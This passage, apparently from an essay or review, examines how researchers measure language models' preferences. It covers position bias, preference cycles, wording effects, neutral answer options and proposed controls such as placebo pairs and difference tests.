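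Wang and colleagues have published the individual labels together with the choices, so someone could take pairs of questions that most models label very differently and check how a weak model labelled them and chose between them. If it labelled them as the other models did but chose inconsistently, its preference is probably weak. If it also got the labels wrong, poor discrimination better explains the inconsistent choices.

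### Counting "always A" as indifference

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had already reported in *Utility Engineering* that more capable models have more coherent preferences, and they treat position bias quite differently. They measured stated preferences by asking 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 described outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of triplets of outcomes formed a cycle, where the model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

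Mazeika and colleagues showed each pair of outcomes in both orders and averaged the answers. A model that always answers "A" therefore counts as choosing each outcome half the time. They interpret this as indifference, which the model had no option to state directly. Wang and colleagues count the same behaviour towards incoherence.

Their best example is GPT-4o's choice between a car and $3,000. It took whichever came first. When the offer rose to $10,000, it took the money in both orders, and when the offer fell to $1,000, it took the car in both orders. Changing the amount works like the coin beside the cup of cola, but unlike the coin, it also gives evidence that the options were told apart. GPT-4o's choice depended on the amount of money, so it could evidently tell money from cars even when it took whichever came first.

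Still, an extra $7,000 is so much that it would also sway a chooser who had not ranked the car against $3,000, or had ranked them only very roughly. An extra $50 would be a better test of indifference.

Mazeika and colleagues argue that, for models in general, "always A" expresses indifference. They call it strong evidence that scores calculated from both orders of the options predict a model's other choices much better than scores from a single order. The evidence is weaker than that, because averaging over both orders would also improve the predictions if a model answered "A" purely out of habit or because it couldn't tell two outcomes apart. In each case the answer contains no information about the outcomes, so an even split is the best way to record it.

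They also treat the growing decisiveness of larger models as a sign that their preferences are becoming complete. But a complete ranking can contain ties, so an indecisive model may already have a complete ranking and just be indifferent between the options.

### Several rankings in one model

Cycles remain even when researchers control for the order of the options. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven openly available models to compare every pair of items within four sets of 50. They presented each pair in both orders and under four wordings, with random letters as labels. Two sets had right answers, since they asked which of two cities has more people and which of two isotopes has the longer half-life. The other two asked which of two jokes is funnier and which of two people a runaway car should hit.

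When choosing whom a car should hit, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B made choices that formed a cycle: it chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. A model that had a single ranking but made random errors would produce a few such cycles by chance. Chawla and colleagues found more and larger violations of a single ranking than chance would produce for nearly every combination of model and task. The excess remained when they looked only at answers to one wording of the question with the options in one order.

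The researchers propose that a model has several rankings and uses different ones on different occasions. Suppose it ranks three people A-B-C a third of the time, B-C-A another third and C-A-B the rest. A then beats B two times out of three, B beats C two times out of three, and C beats A two times out of three. The totals form a cycle even though each answer comes from a consistent ranking. In most cases, a mixture of up to five rankings predicted choices on held-out pairs at least as well as a single ranking did, and sometimes better.

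Chawla and colleagues interpret the different rankings on the moral dilemmas as different systems of value. They find the same statistical pattern on the factual tasks, but there they call it "structured confusion". DeepSeek-R1 14B, for example, puts Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one, which reflects uncertainty about Denver's size rather than plural values.

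We can tell that this is confusion only because we can check the answers against the cities' populations, as we could check Bea's bets against the screens of balls. The dilemmas offer nothing similar to check choices against, so the pattern alone can't show whether a model that switches between rankings is weighing people by different standards or misreading who they are. A tester could ask the model which of the same two people is older, or which is crossing legally. If it answers correctly every time and its choices still form a cycle, misreading is an unlikely explanation.

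The half-life results also show that a coherent ranking proves little about what a model knows. Three models had just one ranking of the isotopes, and Chawla and colleagues suggest that models with no useful knowledge may settle on a single uninformative ranking. A model could then order the isotopes consistently by something irrelevant, such as their names, without knowing which lasts longer.

Chawla and colleagues recognise that errors correlated across items could produce a similar pattern, and that they have no independent evidence that the separate rankings exist inside the models.

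### Fifty ways of asking

In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave five models choices with hardly anything at stake. The models chose between two numbers, two first names or two invented cities, in both orders and under 50 wordings of the question. They chose the larger number 70 to 79% of the time and tended to choose names that were popular for babies in 2020. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the name listed first 82% of the time, while GPT-5 Mini chose the city listed first only 39% of the time.

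The wording of the question changed what the models chose and how consistently they chose it. For each wording, the researchers estimated the share of answers that contradicted the best-fitting ranking. When they asked which of two numbers the model would "put first", only 0.2% of answers did. When they asked which number it would "personally fancy", a third did. The "put first" choices were the most coherent in the study, but they look least like preferences. The model seems to have treated that question as a request to sort, since it overwhelmingly chose by numerical order, and by alphabetical order for names.

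Mazeika and colleagues had found that rewording made little difference. GPT-4o's scores for the outcomes stayed highly correlated when they tried other phrasings, seven languages, deliberate typos, and labels such as "Red" and "Blue" in place of "A" and "B". This is compatible with wording changing a model's choice between two numbers. The numbers are nearly tied, so a small effect can reverse their order, but a change of wording won't reverse the order of outcomes as far apart as saving a child from a terminal illness and keeping a company's model from deletion. A correlation over many outcomes can also stay high while many of the close pairs change places. Models differ too. For Gemini 3 Flash, Blumer and colleagues couldn't distinguish the effect of wording on numbers and names from noise.

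Blumer and colleagues also tried "minimal pairs", in which the two options are as alike as possible except for one feature. In ordinary pairs, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose multiples of ten about half the time. In minimal pairs, they report, being a multiple of ten raised a number's chance of being chosen by more than 30 percentage points. The likely reason for the difference is that multiples of ten lack other features the models favour, such as being prime or having large digits, and in ordinary pairs the effects roughly cancel out. A model may therefore detect and favour a feature even when it chooses options with that feature only half the time.

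### When the model may decline to choose

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, doubt that experiments like these measure lasting preferences. One result they question comes from Mazeika and colleagues, who made GPT-4o choose between saving people in different countries and reported that it values lives in the United States below lives in China, and lives in China below lives in Pakistan. Khan and colleagues compared GPT-4o's answers for 11 countries on two scales, only one of which had a neutral midpoint. The model favoured some countries over others on the scale without a midpoint, but answered "No preference" for every pair of countries when the midpoint was available.

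They conclude that the answers are largely "constructed responses to specific elicitation paradigms". In other experiments that support this general point, they had five models compare job application letters rewritten to express different cultural values. Asking for reasons before the rating shifted the results considerably for several of those values. Asking the model to answer as a career coach instead of a hiring manager did the same.

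GPT-4o's neutral answers may mean that it values all lives equally, or that it has learned that "no preference" is the proper answer to a question about the worth of nationalities. If a model gives the same answer to every pair, its answers don't show that it registered the difference between the options. The forced answers at least show that GPT-4o responds to which country is which. If it favors the same country whichever is listed first, then it has a preference on Wang and colleagues' definition, though perhaps a slight one.

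The coin test could help here if the model could choose between saving ten lives in one country, saving twelve in another, and a neutral answer. A model that values lives equally should pick the twelve, whichever country they are in. A model that still answers "no preference" is avoiding the question. One that picks the ten is giving up two lives to favor a nationality, and the lack of a neutral answer couldn't explain that choice. Mazeika and colleagues varied the numbers of lives to calculate exchange rates between countries, but they offered no neutral answer. Khan and colleagues offered one but averaged ratings and didn't calculate exchange rates.

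Defenders of the research can also point to Wang and colleagues, who found the same rise in coherence in newer models when the models had to do the tasks they chose. This answers the complaint that the models were only stating choices, but not the one about format, because each of the three experiments used a single wording and had no neutral answer. Khan and colleagues accept that models may have stable preferences in narrow areas, and don't claim that such tests are worthless.

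### Tests that are still missing

The five studies differ in what they controlled for.

| Study | Order | Wording | Identical options | Separate difference test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Random, with a fitted position term | One per experiment | No | No, but models labelled the questions |
| Mazeika and colleagues | Both orders | Several, plus languages and labels | No | No |
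| Chawla and colleagues | Both orders | Four | No | No, but two tasks had right answers |
| Blumer and colleagues | Both orders | 50 | No | No, but they used minimal pairs |
| Khan and colleagues | Both orders for the countries | Several scales and roles | No | No |

Anthropic has also run task-preference tests on its own models. According to Wang and colleagues, the system cards (reports that accompany a new model) for Claude 4, Claude Mythos and Claude Opus 4.6 describe choices with consequences, but cover only Claude models and five features: helpfulness, harmlessness, difficulty, urgency and how much agency the task involves. Wang and colleagues don't say how Anthropic handled order or wording in those tests.

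None of the five studies appears to have included pairs of identical options, which food researchers call placebo pairs. A tester could offer the same job description as both options, add a "no preference" button, and compare the answers with those for different jobs. She could then replace one copy with a paraphrase to see how often wording alone determines the choice.

A separate difference test needs more care with a language model than with a taster. Two job descriptions nearly always differ in their words, so a model could pass a triangle test by matching phrases. To prevent this, the tester should describe one job twice in different words and another job once, then ask for the odd one out. Passing would show only that the model can tell the jobs apart in some respect, which may not be the one its preference is supposed to be about. If the claim is that models avoid tedious work, she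 should ask which of two tasks will take the longer answer, and check by having the model do both. She should use the same models, format and description lengths as in the choices, since a model that can compare two short questions may fail to compare two long assignments.

People who test the preferences of adults with disabilities also check whether a person will work for the thing they chose. Wang and colleagues cite a similar attempt by Zhou and Ackerman, who used models' preferences as an incentive to perform better and found no reliable effect. The preferences may be too weak to motivate the models, or a promised reward may not affect how a model does its current task.

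The carer's check with a known favourite would also work for language models. If a model reliably chooses a leisure question over an obscene one, in either order, but splits evenly between two questions about relationships and can correctly describe how they differ, it is probably indifferent between those two. Llama 3.3 70B has a strong bias towards whichever job comes first, so it would have to pass the same check on jobs before anyone could conclude that it is indifferent between them.
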